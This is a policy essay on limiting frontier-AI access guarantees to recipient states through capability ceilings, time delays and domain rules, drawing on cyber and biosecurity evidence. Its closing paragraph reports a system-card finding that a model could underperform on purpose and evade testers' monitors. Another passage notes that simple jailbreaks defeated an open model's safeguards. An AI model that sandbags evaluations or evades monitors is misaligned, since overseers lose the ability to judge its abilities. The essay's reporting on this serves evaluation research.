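# Capability ceilings and time delays as rules for withholding frontier AI from recipient states

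## What an access guarantee is and three ways to limit it

An access guarantee is a promise that a state forgoing frontier AI development will be able to use models that others build. Frontier AI here means the most capable current general-purpose systems, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude models. The supplier is the state or company that provides the models, and the recipient is the state that holds the promise. Researchers have suggested versions of this bargain since at least 2023, usually as part of a larger plan to control dangerous AI, but they have said less about how much access the recipient would get. A supplier is unlikely to share every model as soon as it is ready, so the guarantee has to specify exceptions. It can limit access in three basic ways: by withholding models that are too dangerous, supplying every model late, or supplying models only for some uses.

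### What the bargain buys

Few states can give up building frontier AI, because few could build it. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a study of how dependent countries might cope with American export controls, report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. All fifty of the top-ranked foundation models come from those two countries. They judge frontier training to be out of reach for a state that starts with little. Such a state gives up almost nothing by promising not to build, and the promise has almost no value to the supplier.

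A promise not to build frontier AI is worth more from a state with enough money, engineers and electricity to try. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a scenario in which the NATO members and China sign a treaty limiting development, while some states outside it keep a much smaller but real ability to build frontier models. States that accept such limits give up some of AI's possible benefits, so most proposals of this kind also plan for the restrictions to end. Access to someone else's models is another way to make up for the loss.

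*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) comes closest to arguing for the bargain in its pure form. Countries racing to deploy AI may take more risk than is good for everyone, since the winner stands to gain so much. If the leaders commit to sharing technology and money, losing looks less bad. A lagging state might then do better by cutting its own AI spending and taking the benefits than by gambling on a winner-takes-all race. The argument works only if the lagging state believes the promise. The paper also reports that in some formal models of AI competition, sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and laggard, and so draws the laggard into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. That risk is most obvious with sharing chips and training methods, and presumably smaller with sharing the use of a finished model.

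*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a fuller treaty design, which takes its name and some of its logic from the nuclear bargain. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe systems, and work together to keep high-risk AI out of the hands of nonmembers. Sharing the benefits compensates members for the burden of the other two commitments. Recipients could choose among benefits including subsidised use of deployed frontier models, computing capacity reserved for running them, help with adapting them to local needs, and cash. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and so lose access to frontier hardware and software. Members could keep their own frontier developers as long as they regulated them properly.

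Other proposals vary what recipient states must do or what they get in return. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests an international body that would offer its members safe AI technology if they accepted stricter regulation or limits on military AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses advanced chips as the inducement, which states could import only if they had a certified regulatory regime. Forethought, a research group, advises middle powers to host secure data centres for frontier companies in return for guaranteed access. Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate the kind of assurance governments already seek for energy and defence supplies, with published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and remedies when access fails. Their proposal comes closest to a list of contract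 terms, though it too doesn't ask states to promise not to build their own frontier AI.

### The position in 2026

No agreement known to be in force contains an access guarantee of this kind. In August 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski wrote that model access depended on the export bureaucracies of two states, the terms of service of individual firms, and ad hoc bargains between governments.

In one of those bargains, the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China, and secured a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. The bargain did not require it to give up AI development, and it has produced its own Falcon family of models.

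At the G7 summit in June 2026, leaders discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use American frontier models, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). This access would have been an exemption from a ban on foreign users, rather than something offered in return for restraint. As the summit closed, French President Macron expected progress within weeks, Stargardter reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Nine governments reached an accord in November, but it is about protecting AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*.

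### Using a model and holding its weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. Most users have neither, and instead send requests through an application or a programming interface to computers that the supplier controls. A guarantee could promise either the weights themselves or this remote access, and the choice affects nearly every other clause.

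The ban that the G7 leaders were discussing shows how quickly a promise of network access can fail without protection. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend all access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the same day that the company would have to switch both models off for every customer to comply. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the company could not separate users by nationality at short notice. Businesses that used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access too, because the legal duty fell on the models' supplier. On 26 June the government exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for the more specialised model. International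 access to the widely used model returned on 1 July, with tighter guardrails.

Anthropic did not want to withdraw the models and said so publicly. A recipient whose only contract was with Anthropic would still have had no access on 13 June. A guarantee therefore also has to bind the government that can order a withdrawal.

Sharing weights avoids the problem, since no directive can recall a file stored on the recipient's own machines, but it creates others. The supplier cannot monitor how the recipient uses the weights or take them back after a breach, and O'Keefe warns that a state might leave the agreement and keep the shared weights and computing hardware. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that someone with access to the weights can cheaply undo that training.

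Holding a model's weights also gives a state less independence than it might seem, because the state still needs expensive hardware to run the model. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone may download), and recommended running it on clusters of sixty-four or more accelerator chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national facility for serving models would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars, but they still advise governments to keep locally stored weights as a fallback.

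The supplier can therefore enforce the recipient's promise by cutting off access, but the same power may lead the recipient to doubt the supplier's promise. Dennis and colleagues note that if the supplier reneges, a state that has planned around shared benefits can end up more vulnerable than it was before the offer. A state that has let its own AI programme lapse would be even worse off. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) observes that, even while access lasts, hosted use may expose a recipient's prompts and the model's outputs to the provider. A health ministry might accept that exposure more readily than a defence ministry would.

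### Three ways to write the limit

Suppliers may limit access to prevent misuse or to preserve their own advantage. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group, which it identified as Chinese, had used its coding agent to attack roughly thirty organisations, with the agent doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the episode showed that attackers can abuse closed models through ordinary commercial accounts. If a promise of access to a friendly government covers the whole country, it extends to anyone who can open an account there. Companies and states may also want to keep their best systems to themselves because they benefit from exclusivity. A recipient can accept a limit that helps prevent misuse and still suspect that it also protects the supplier's advantage. The three designs differ in how much room they leave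 for that suspicion.

A **capability ceiling** withholds any model above a defined level of dangerous capability, however old the model is. A specimen clause might read:

> The Supplier shall give the Recipient access to each model on the day of its commercial release, except that the Supplier shall withhold any model, whatever its age, that exceeds the threshold in Annex A.

The effect of this limit depends on the annex and on the dangerous-capability evaluation that applies it, which tests whether a model can materially help someone cause serious harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. AI companies already set similar thresholds for themselves. If the threshold stays fixed while new models improve, the recipient may eventually get nothing new.

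A **time delay** withholds every model for a fixed interval and then supplies it, whatever it can do:

> The Supplier shall give the Recipient access to every model twelve months after first providing that model to any outside customer, regardless of the model's capabilities.

The twelve months are only an example. This clause doesn't require anyone to measure danger. It gives the supplier a head start and the world some adaptation time, which is the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, when defenders can prepare. After the delay, recipients get the model even if defenders have done nothing.

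A **domain rule** supplies a model for some uses and withholds or delays it for others:

> The Supplier shall give the Recipient access to each model on its commercial release for the health uses in Annex B, and shall withhold access to it for the cyber operations in Annex C.

This looks like the generous option, since a hospital would not have to wait for access because others might use the model for hacking. It relies on safeguards, which stop a model from giving harmful help it could otherwise give, and on someone being able to tell uses apart. The June dispute suggests how hard that can be. By Anthropic's account, the technique behind the government's order essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which people who defend computer systems also ask for every day. Annex C would have to either allow or prohibit that request.

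The three limits suit different forms of delivery. Under a time delay, the supplier can transfer the model's weights once the delay ends, if it accepts that the transfer is final. It can also transfer weights under a capability ceiling, but if evaluators later discover that they underrated a model, the supplier can withdraw it only if the recipient uses it over a network. A domain rule hardly makes sense for weights, because a recipient that can remove the model's refusals can use it in any domain.

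### Four tests

**Predictability** is how well the recipient can tell what it will get and when. Current practice offers little of it. The June directive gave no specific details of the security concern behind it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote in October that the US administration had still not published its framework for frontier models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it ruled out sharing them with foreign governments. Days earlier, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) had relayed a report that Washington had dropped its request that developers keep unreleased models from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them for safety. Companies have fared no better, judging by The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, which concerns a programme that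 gives selected firms early access. A fixed date for access would be more predictable, but only if the parties agree on which event the delay is counted from.

**Safety value** refers to the harms a rule prevents or postpones, which depend on whom the rule delays. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* argues that a state agency or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, buy access through an intermediary, or switch to a comparable foreign release, while defenders with little money often can't. Any comparison of rules therefore has to consider each actor separately. A rule that delays a recipient's hospitals and network engineers for a year while the recipient's attackers find another route has negative safety value in that domain.

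Tests can show roughly how good the other route is. British and American government testers reported in July 2026 that Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten. Withholding a closed model that month would still have denied an attacker some capability, but much less than all of it.

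**Verifiability** is whether each side can check the other's compliance. The supplier wants to know that the recipient is not training a frontier model at an undeclared site. The recipient wants to know that the model it receives is the one in the contract, not a weakened version, and that a model the supplier calls too dangerous really is. O'Keefe concedes that nobody yet knows whether states can monitor and enforce an AI agreement at a cost they would accept, but this covers only the supplier's checks on the recipient.

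**Acceptance** is whether a state would sign the agreement and stay in it. After the June withdrawal, Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. By the time NATO leaders met in Ankara in July, the US government was deciding which allies could use the most cyber-capable models, and Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Europe was tired of waiting. These countries were US allies, and nobody had asked them to give anything up. States with weaker ties to the US have an older reason for doubt, which Dennis and colleagues draw from foreign aid. Rich countries have had a United Nations aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income for decades, but only five of 31 exceeded it in 2023.

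## Which dangers shrink as a model ages

A model is as capable a year after its release as it was on the first day. A time delay therefore makes people safer only if someone uses the time to prepare, for example by repairing software, stocking hospitals or training staff. Before choosing between a ceiling and a delay, or deciding how long the delay should last, a drafter has to identify the harm the clause is meant to prevent and ask whether anyone can reduce it in the time available.

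### The argument for waiting

The usual case for a delay has four steps. A dangerous capability appears first among a few developers. They and other defenders use the lead to prepare. Their preparations reach the people and systems at risk. When everyone else gets the capability, it does less harm than it would have when it first appeared.

In the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls this adaptation time an "adaptation buffer". Toner notes that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while matching any given level of performance quickly gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. A policy aimed at the frontier can therefore concentrate on a few costly systems, but one aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a beginner hack a power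 grid, has to cover more people each year. Toner expects the second kind of policy to become more invasive as it becomes less effective.

Nuclear weapons have been easier to contain because a bomb still needs enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that AI lacks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes the same comparison and adds that even nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Toner would accept some measures that slow the spread of a dangerous ability, but mainly wants governments to anticipate that spread and prepare for it.

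*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this preparation adaptation, and defines it as reducing the harm to expect from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. The paper divides the measures into those that avoid a harmful use, those that defend against it and those that remedy the damage. For a water company facing hackers, these might be prosecuting the people who sell attack tools, patching the control software, and keeping staff who can run the pumps by hand, which works even if the attacker's model is excellent.

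Leading AI developers don't necessarily lose their lead when costs fall. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an access effect, by which more actors can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, by which every actor gets more performance for the same money. The biggest spenders benefit from the performance effect too, so they can keep reaching new capabilities first while older ones spread. Old models may therefore also be less dangerous because defenders can use newer ones. Toner has heard this described as GPT-6-level defence against GPT-5-level hacking, and thinks it can work to some extent in some cases.

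A model's dangers shrink less with age for the state that receives it late. That state's banks defend themselves with last year's model while the supplier's banks use this year's, and their attackers may have obtained a better one.

### Where the argument can fail

The supplier does not control how long its lead lasts. Adaptation time ends when anyone, anywhere, makes a comparable ability widely available, and an access agreement between two states won't bind whoever does so. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, especially if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive at once.

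Some models also grow more dangerous after release. Elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and further training that people use to bring out a model's capabilities, keeps improving while the underlying model stays the same. Toner raises the possibility of new techniques that suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. If someone develops such a technique during a delay, the model will be more dangerous when the recipient gets it than when the supplier first withheld it.

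Some defenders are also slow. The organisations with the least money tend to have the oldest systems, and they may not know what to prepare for. Besides delaying the spread, Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by forecasting earlier, for example by measuring uplift, the increase in what a person can accomplish with a model compared with other resources. A supplier could do some of this forecasting for the recipient at little risk by describing, on the first day of the delay, what kinds of attack the withheld model makes easier. Without a duty to do so, the recipient might wait twelve months and learn of the danger only on delivery.

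Finally, some harms have no fix to prepare. How much this matters depends on the harm, and software and biology make a useful pair.

### What Project Glasswing gave defenders

The case for a delay is strongest for software flaws. Once a developer corrects a flaw and users install the update, attacks that relied on it stop working, however good the attacker's model is. The software's owner can also use the same model as an attacker to find the flaw.

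Anthropic tried something close to the four steps with Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April 2026, which gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The founding partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and about fifty organisations had access at the start. Anthropic added roughly 150 more on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The enlarged group spanned more than fifteen countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

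The partners found flaws quickly, with more than ten thousand of high or critical severity by 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Disclosures also jumped across the industry. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 serious flaws published by notable organisations in June, roughly three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos.

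Repairs came more slowly, at least in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than a thousand open-source projects, and by late May it had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, of which they had patched 75. The 90-day period it allowed for repairs had barely begun, but some maintainers were already asking Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

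By 2 November the backlog was larger. VulnCheck, a firm that sells vulnerability data, examined the public ledger as of that date in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 findings, of which the ledger marked 217 as fixed. In the previous eight weeks, the number of findings had grown by nearly 12,000 and the number of fixes by 15.

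That ratio makes the programme look worse than it was. Most of the findings were candidates that no person had checked. Outside reviewers had examined 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The ledger also seems to miss repairs. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) noticed in September that it listed 202, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its own dashboard. By the end of November the company had confirmed patches for 629 of 5,087 flaws, or about one in eight, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). These figures cover only the open-source scan, so they leave out whatever Apple or Microsoft repaired in their own products.

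Some of the flaws were also less serious than they first appeared. Garrity reports that, among findings rated by both Claude and a project's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports outright, and nine were still awaiting a decision.

Withholding a model for longer gives open-source maintainers more time to fix flaws, but it doesn't add maintainers, and the bottleneck was people. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company's own reviewers couldn't keep up with the findings. Business customers using a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic thinks this was mainly because they were fixing their own code and didn't have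 to wait for volunteers.

### How long the head start lasted

The public waited nine weeks for a model of the same class. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which has safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company had earlier considered all existing safeguards insufficient. Anthropic kept a less restricted version for vetted defenders.

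Attackers had to wait about five months for a model that was comparable to Mythos Preview and lacked effective safeguards. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI had published the weights of GLM-5.3 by early September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete working attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. In one set of 410 attempts, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but an assessment by a US government testing centre also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber capability.

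If the twelve-month specimen clause had covered Mythos Preview, counted from when partners received it in April 2026, the recipient would have waited until April 2027. From September 2026, both its attackers and its defenders could have downloaded something similar. For the last seven months, the clause would have done little to limit access to hacking ability while still withholding the model's other uses.

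The software industry also uses time delays, and has started to shorten them. Someone who finds a flaw traditionally keeps the details private for 90 days so that the developer can fix it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in 2027. Zorz (2026) explains in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the reason is AI, which makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. Keeping a flaw private protects users only while attackers don't know about it. Similarly, a delay in supplying a model is likely to lose its defensive value as equivalent models appear, whatever date the contract gives.

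### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 3 November Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, though Horne expected trouble.

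Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports that attackers took software that security testers had built for authorised practice attacks and ran it with cheap open models, or with commercial models to which they bought access from illegal resellers. The resulting agents worked fast, searched exhaustively and cost little. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October.

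None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. The agency's examples were a forgotten key and an unprotected interface. These might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an AI agent can find them in minutes. The agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

This weakens the argument for delay but does not defeat it. Glasswing's partners were looking for subtle mistakes in important code, while many of the victims in the autumn had apparently left openings in their systems that they had had years to close. Withholding a frontier model for another twelve months seems unlikely to have changed that. The resellers are a further problem, since people in a state with no official access to a model may still buy it illegally.

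The evidence doesn't show that GLM-5.3 caused the rise, although the rise began in or around the month after the model's weights came out. Blanco reports that by 6 October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had found no serious attack publicly tied to the model. In November the agency blamed open models in general. Its reports also don't provide a count of successful attacks to compare with the number of patched flaws. The autumn may have been much worse without Glasswing, but nobody has measured its effect.

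The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defence is still immature. A plausible reason for the imbalance is that a criminal loses very little if an agent crashes a stranger's server, while a hospital that lets an agent rewrite its network settings could lose its patient records. Defenders may therefore need more time to adapt to a model than attackers need to adopt it.

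For a recipient state, the danger from a cyber-capable model falls with time, but only in widely used products whose makers issue updates, and only for users who install them. A recipient outside Glasswing benefited when Mozilla fixed Firefox, for example. But no foreign partner would scan a program that the recipient's tax office wrote for its own use in 2009. Under a time delay, the recipient's defenders cannot use the model to check that code until the delay ends, unless the agreement gives them earlier access.

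### Harms that nobody can patch

Defenses against biological weapons take longer to deploy than defenses against cyberattacks. A developer can send a software fix to a billion devices overnight, while a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and kept cold until people receive it. Methods for making biological weapons also remain useful after they are discovered. An attack on a browser may stop working after the next update, but a method for growing a dangerous virus still works after a laboratory has noticed it.

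In 2025, Toner believed the adaptation buffer had already begun because models were close to helping novices make known pathogens. She suggests screening synthetic DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease surveillance, and developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens. Her essay gives no timetable for these measures, and a drafter considering a twelve-month delay needs at least a rough one.

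Developers can't use a twelve-month delay to make a specific vaccine against a pathogen that someone may choose or design after the delay ends. They can start only once there is an outbreak. The obvious benchmark for how long they would then need is the COVID-19 vaccines. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and British regulators authorised the first fully trialled vaccine that December. Eleven months was extraordinarily fast and is shorter than the delay, but that period began when scientists already knew which virus they were fighting.

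Distribution takes even longer. A year after that first authorisation, most people in low-income countries had not received a single vaccine dose. A recipient of an access guarantee might well be a middle-income state with its own factories, and do better. But it might also find, as many states did, that the countries with the vaccine supplied their own people first.

General defences can start earlier, and a delay is of some use for them. A well-funded government could probably stockpile masks within a year or two. It could write a DNA-screening rule sooner, though the rule would have gaps until sellers in other countries followed it too. Surveillance needs laboratories and trained staff, which take years to put in place. Researchers have worked for decades on a universal flu vaccine, one of Toner's examples. Compared with this range of timelines, delays of six, twelve or even twenty-four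 months look short, and none of these measures removes the danger the way a patch removes a software flaw.

Postponing such a harm still has value. If a model would help someone start an epidemic, withholding it for a year makes that epidemic less likely during that year, but the supplier would have no reason to think the danger had passed when the year ended. If biological misuse is the concern, it is more logical to withhold the model until there is evidence that defences work, or that withholding has become futile because others offer the same ability, than until a set date. That favours a capability ceiling over a delay, although the falling costs Toner describes will eventually undermine the ceiling too. A ceiling could also hold back work on biological defences, since the withheld model might have helped the recipient's scientists with vaccines.

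The division between software and biology has exceptions. Some industrial machines run for decades on code that nobody can safely update, and a smallpox vaccine already exists. For each harm, a drafter should ask whether someone can build the remedy before the attack, how long it takes to reach the people exposed, and who will pay for it.

### When the aim is to stay ahead

If the supplier wants to keep a military or economic advantage, the age of the model hardly matters, because the advantage depends on the gap between what the two sides have.

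A fixed twelve-month delay works rather well for keeping a recipient behind the supplier. Every model reaches the recipient eventually, but by then the supplier has a newer one, so the recipient stays twelve months behind. If progress speeds up, the same delay means a bigger difference in ability. A capability ceiling is poorly suited to this aim, because a model that was very good at designing engines but posed no special danger would go to the recipient's manufacturers on the day of release.

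Keeping a lead is a slightly odd motive in an access guarantee, since the recipient has already promised not to build a rival. The supplier may still want its own companies to use a new model first, or may not want its armed forces to face an opponent that has it. It may also fear that the recipient will pass the model to a stronger competitor, but the parties can address that risk through security rules without making the recipient's hospitals wait.

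Suppliers will be tempted to describe all this as protection against terrorists. Toner thinks some advocates of nonproliferation already use misuse as a "fig leaf" for other worries and lose credibility as a result. A policy without a goal is also hard to call a failure or to end. American controls on chip exports show how such vagueness can last. Toner told Robert Wiblin in an interview that there had been very little agreement about their goal, partly because officials could support anything that would hurt China without deciding what it was for.

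In an access guarantee the confusion would show up in a practical way. Suppose the supplier says that a delay exists to allow time for repairs. The recipient pays engineers to patch its power stations, shows that they have finished, and asks for a shorter wait. If the supplier refuses because it really wanted a commercial lead, the recipient has good reason to doubt every other safety claim in the agreement. The text should therefore state the purpose of the delay and what would end it. For a delay meant to protect software, it might read:

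> The Supplier may withhold a model for up to twelve months to give operators of the systems in Annex D time to repair flaws the model can find. The period shall end early if those repairs are complete or a model of comparable cyber capability becomes publicly available.

For a delay meant to preserve a lead:

> The Supplier shall withhold each model for twelve months to preserve its military and commercial advantage. Improvements in the Recipient's defences shall not shorten this period.

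Few governments would be happy to sign the clause about preserving an advantage, but they could ask for cheaper access or a shorter delay in exchange for agreeing to stay behind.

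## Writing a capability ceiling

The annex to a capability ceiling has to describe a dangerous model precisely enough for two governments to agree on whether a given model fits. AI companies have published such descriptions since 2023, and a drafter will probably start by copying one. But when a model fits a company's description, the company adds safeguards and usually sells the model anyway, whereas a ceiling in an access agreement would deny the recipient the model.

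### The harm and the help that counts

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. Reaching it triggers Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the weights.

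The upper threshold covers systems that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" now needed to invent new weapons of this kind. Unusually precise footnotes specify a weapon that could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19, a team of users with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, and a pool of perhaps hundreds of experts whom the model replaces. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Once a system crosses the threshold, the same protections apply to more uses. Anthropic also promises to advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

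OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. The company does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical for cyber if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that the High threshold for cyber was vague and that the Critical one sounded extremely high.

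Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon also tie deployment to thresholds. The companies differ substantially in how they define and test them, according to Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

A word like "significantly" causes little trouble in a policy that one company both writes and applies, but in an agreement the supplier and the recipient would each interpret it in their own favor. Gupta and colleagues, a group of Amazon researchers and outside specialists, break significant help into testable parts. They assume a user who has taken some college courses in the field but has no degree in it. For nuclear weapons, the user need not have taken any courses. The chemical, biological and radiological attacks they consider are meant to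 cause at least a hundred casualties. They compare the help with an ordinary internet search and count it as material if the improvement is statistically significant and raises a score by at least a tenth of its possible range.

Other experts might reasonably choose a twentieth or a fifth, but a recipient can dispute a number before signing and check afterwards whether the supplier applied it.

### What the tests measure

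The cheapest tests are sets of exam questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, which first appeared in 2025, covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. Each question has four to ten statements, and the test-taker must select all the correct ones and no others. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the 107 questions in the 2026 version that don't need images. Human experts scored 21.1 per cent. Beam, the company's own open-weight model, scored 52 per cent, and GLM-5.2, the best of the thirteen open models in the report's comparison, scored 56.4 per cent.

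On a similar test about pathogens that could serve as weapons, all thirteen models beat the human experts' reference score of 31 per cent, and the lowest scored 48.3 per cent. If Annex A set its ceiling at the experts' score on this test, a supplier would probably have to withhold all its frontier models, even though the recipient's citizens could download any of the thirteen tested.

A virology exam doesn't test whether a model can help someone make a virus. Researchers have tried to measure uplift more directly by giving novices a task and letting only some of them use AI. The effect can be large for tasks done on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

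Gupta and colleagues tested planning instead. They had 527 novices write plans for attacks in an imaginary scenario, with or without a pre-release model. One group worked without the model and then used it to revise their plans, which let the study measure help with writing a plan separately from help with improving one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI. They rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19 per cent of biological cases and 69 per cent of chemical ones, and the rate was well above the study's 10 per cent cut-off in all four fields. But the uplift was material only for radiological weapons, and it was smallest for biological ones. The model would therefore have exceeded a ceiling based on expert-level instruction in all four fields, but one based on material uplift only for radiological weapons.

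The hardest test so far took place in a real laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. They gave about half of them, chosen at random, access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The others had the internet but no AI. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants tried to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Nobody taught them how or told them which materials to use.

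Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed all three core tasks, against 6.6 per cent of the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8 per cent succeeded, against 55.3) and got further through most of the intermediate steps. After pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

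The trial was a weaker test than the researchers had hoped. They had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group to finish, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also tested models from mid-2025 and left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why exam scores and uplift diverge. Experts write the exam questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when the answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often recommended incorrect sequences and materials, and participants with AI ordered the right ones no more often than those without it. Some laboratory skills are also easier to copy from a person than to read about, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single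 AI model.

An exam could therefore serve as a cheap first screen, with a controlled trial for models that exceed a set score. But trials are slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. If the supplier may withhold a model until a trial is complete, the ceiling also imposes a delay, and the annex should set a maximum length for it.

### How hard the testers must try

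The same model can score very differently depending on how testers measure it. One of Reflection AI's tests asked models to disguise ten DNA sequences so that a seller's safety screening would miss them. Beam averaged 27.9 per cent across all its attempts, but 51.6 per cent when the testers counted only the best of three attempts at each sequence. If the ceiling were 50 per cent, Beam would be under it by the first measure and over it by the second, and the treaty's negotiators may never have discussed which to use. Counting the best attempt is fairer if an attacker can tell which one worked.

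Professional testers also miss things. In an October 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic said that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. More recently, testers have also had to consider that a model may underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade their monitors. A low score is now weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, although this finding does not mean that Astra underperformed on purpose in its ordinary evaluations.

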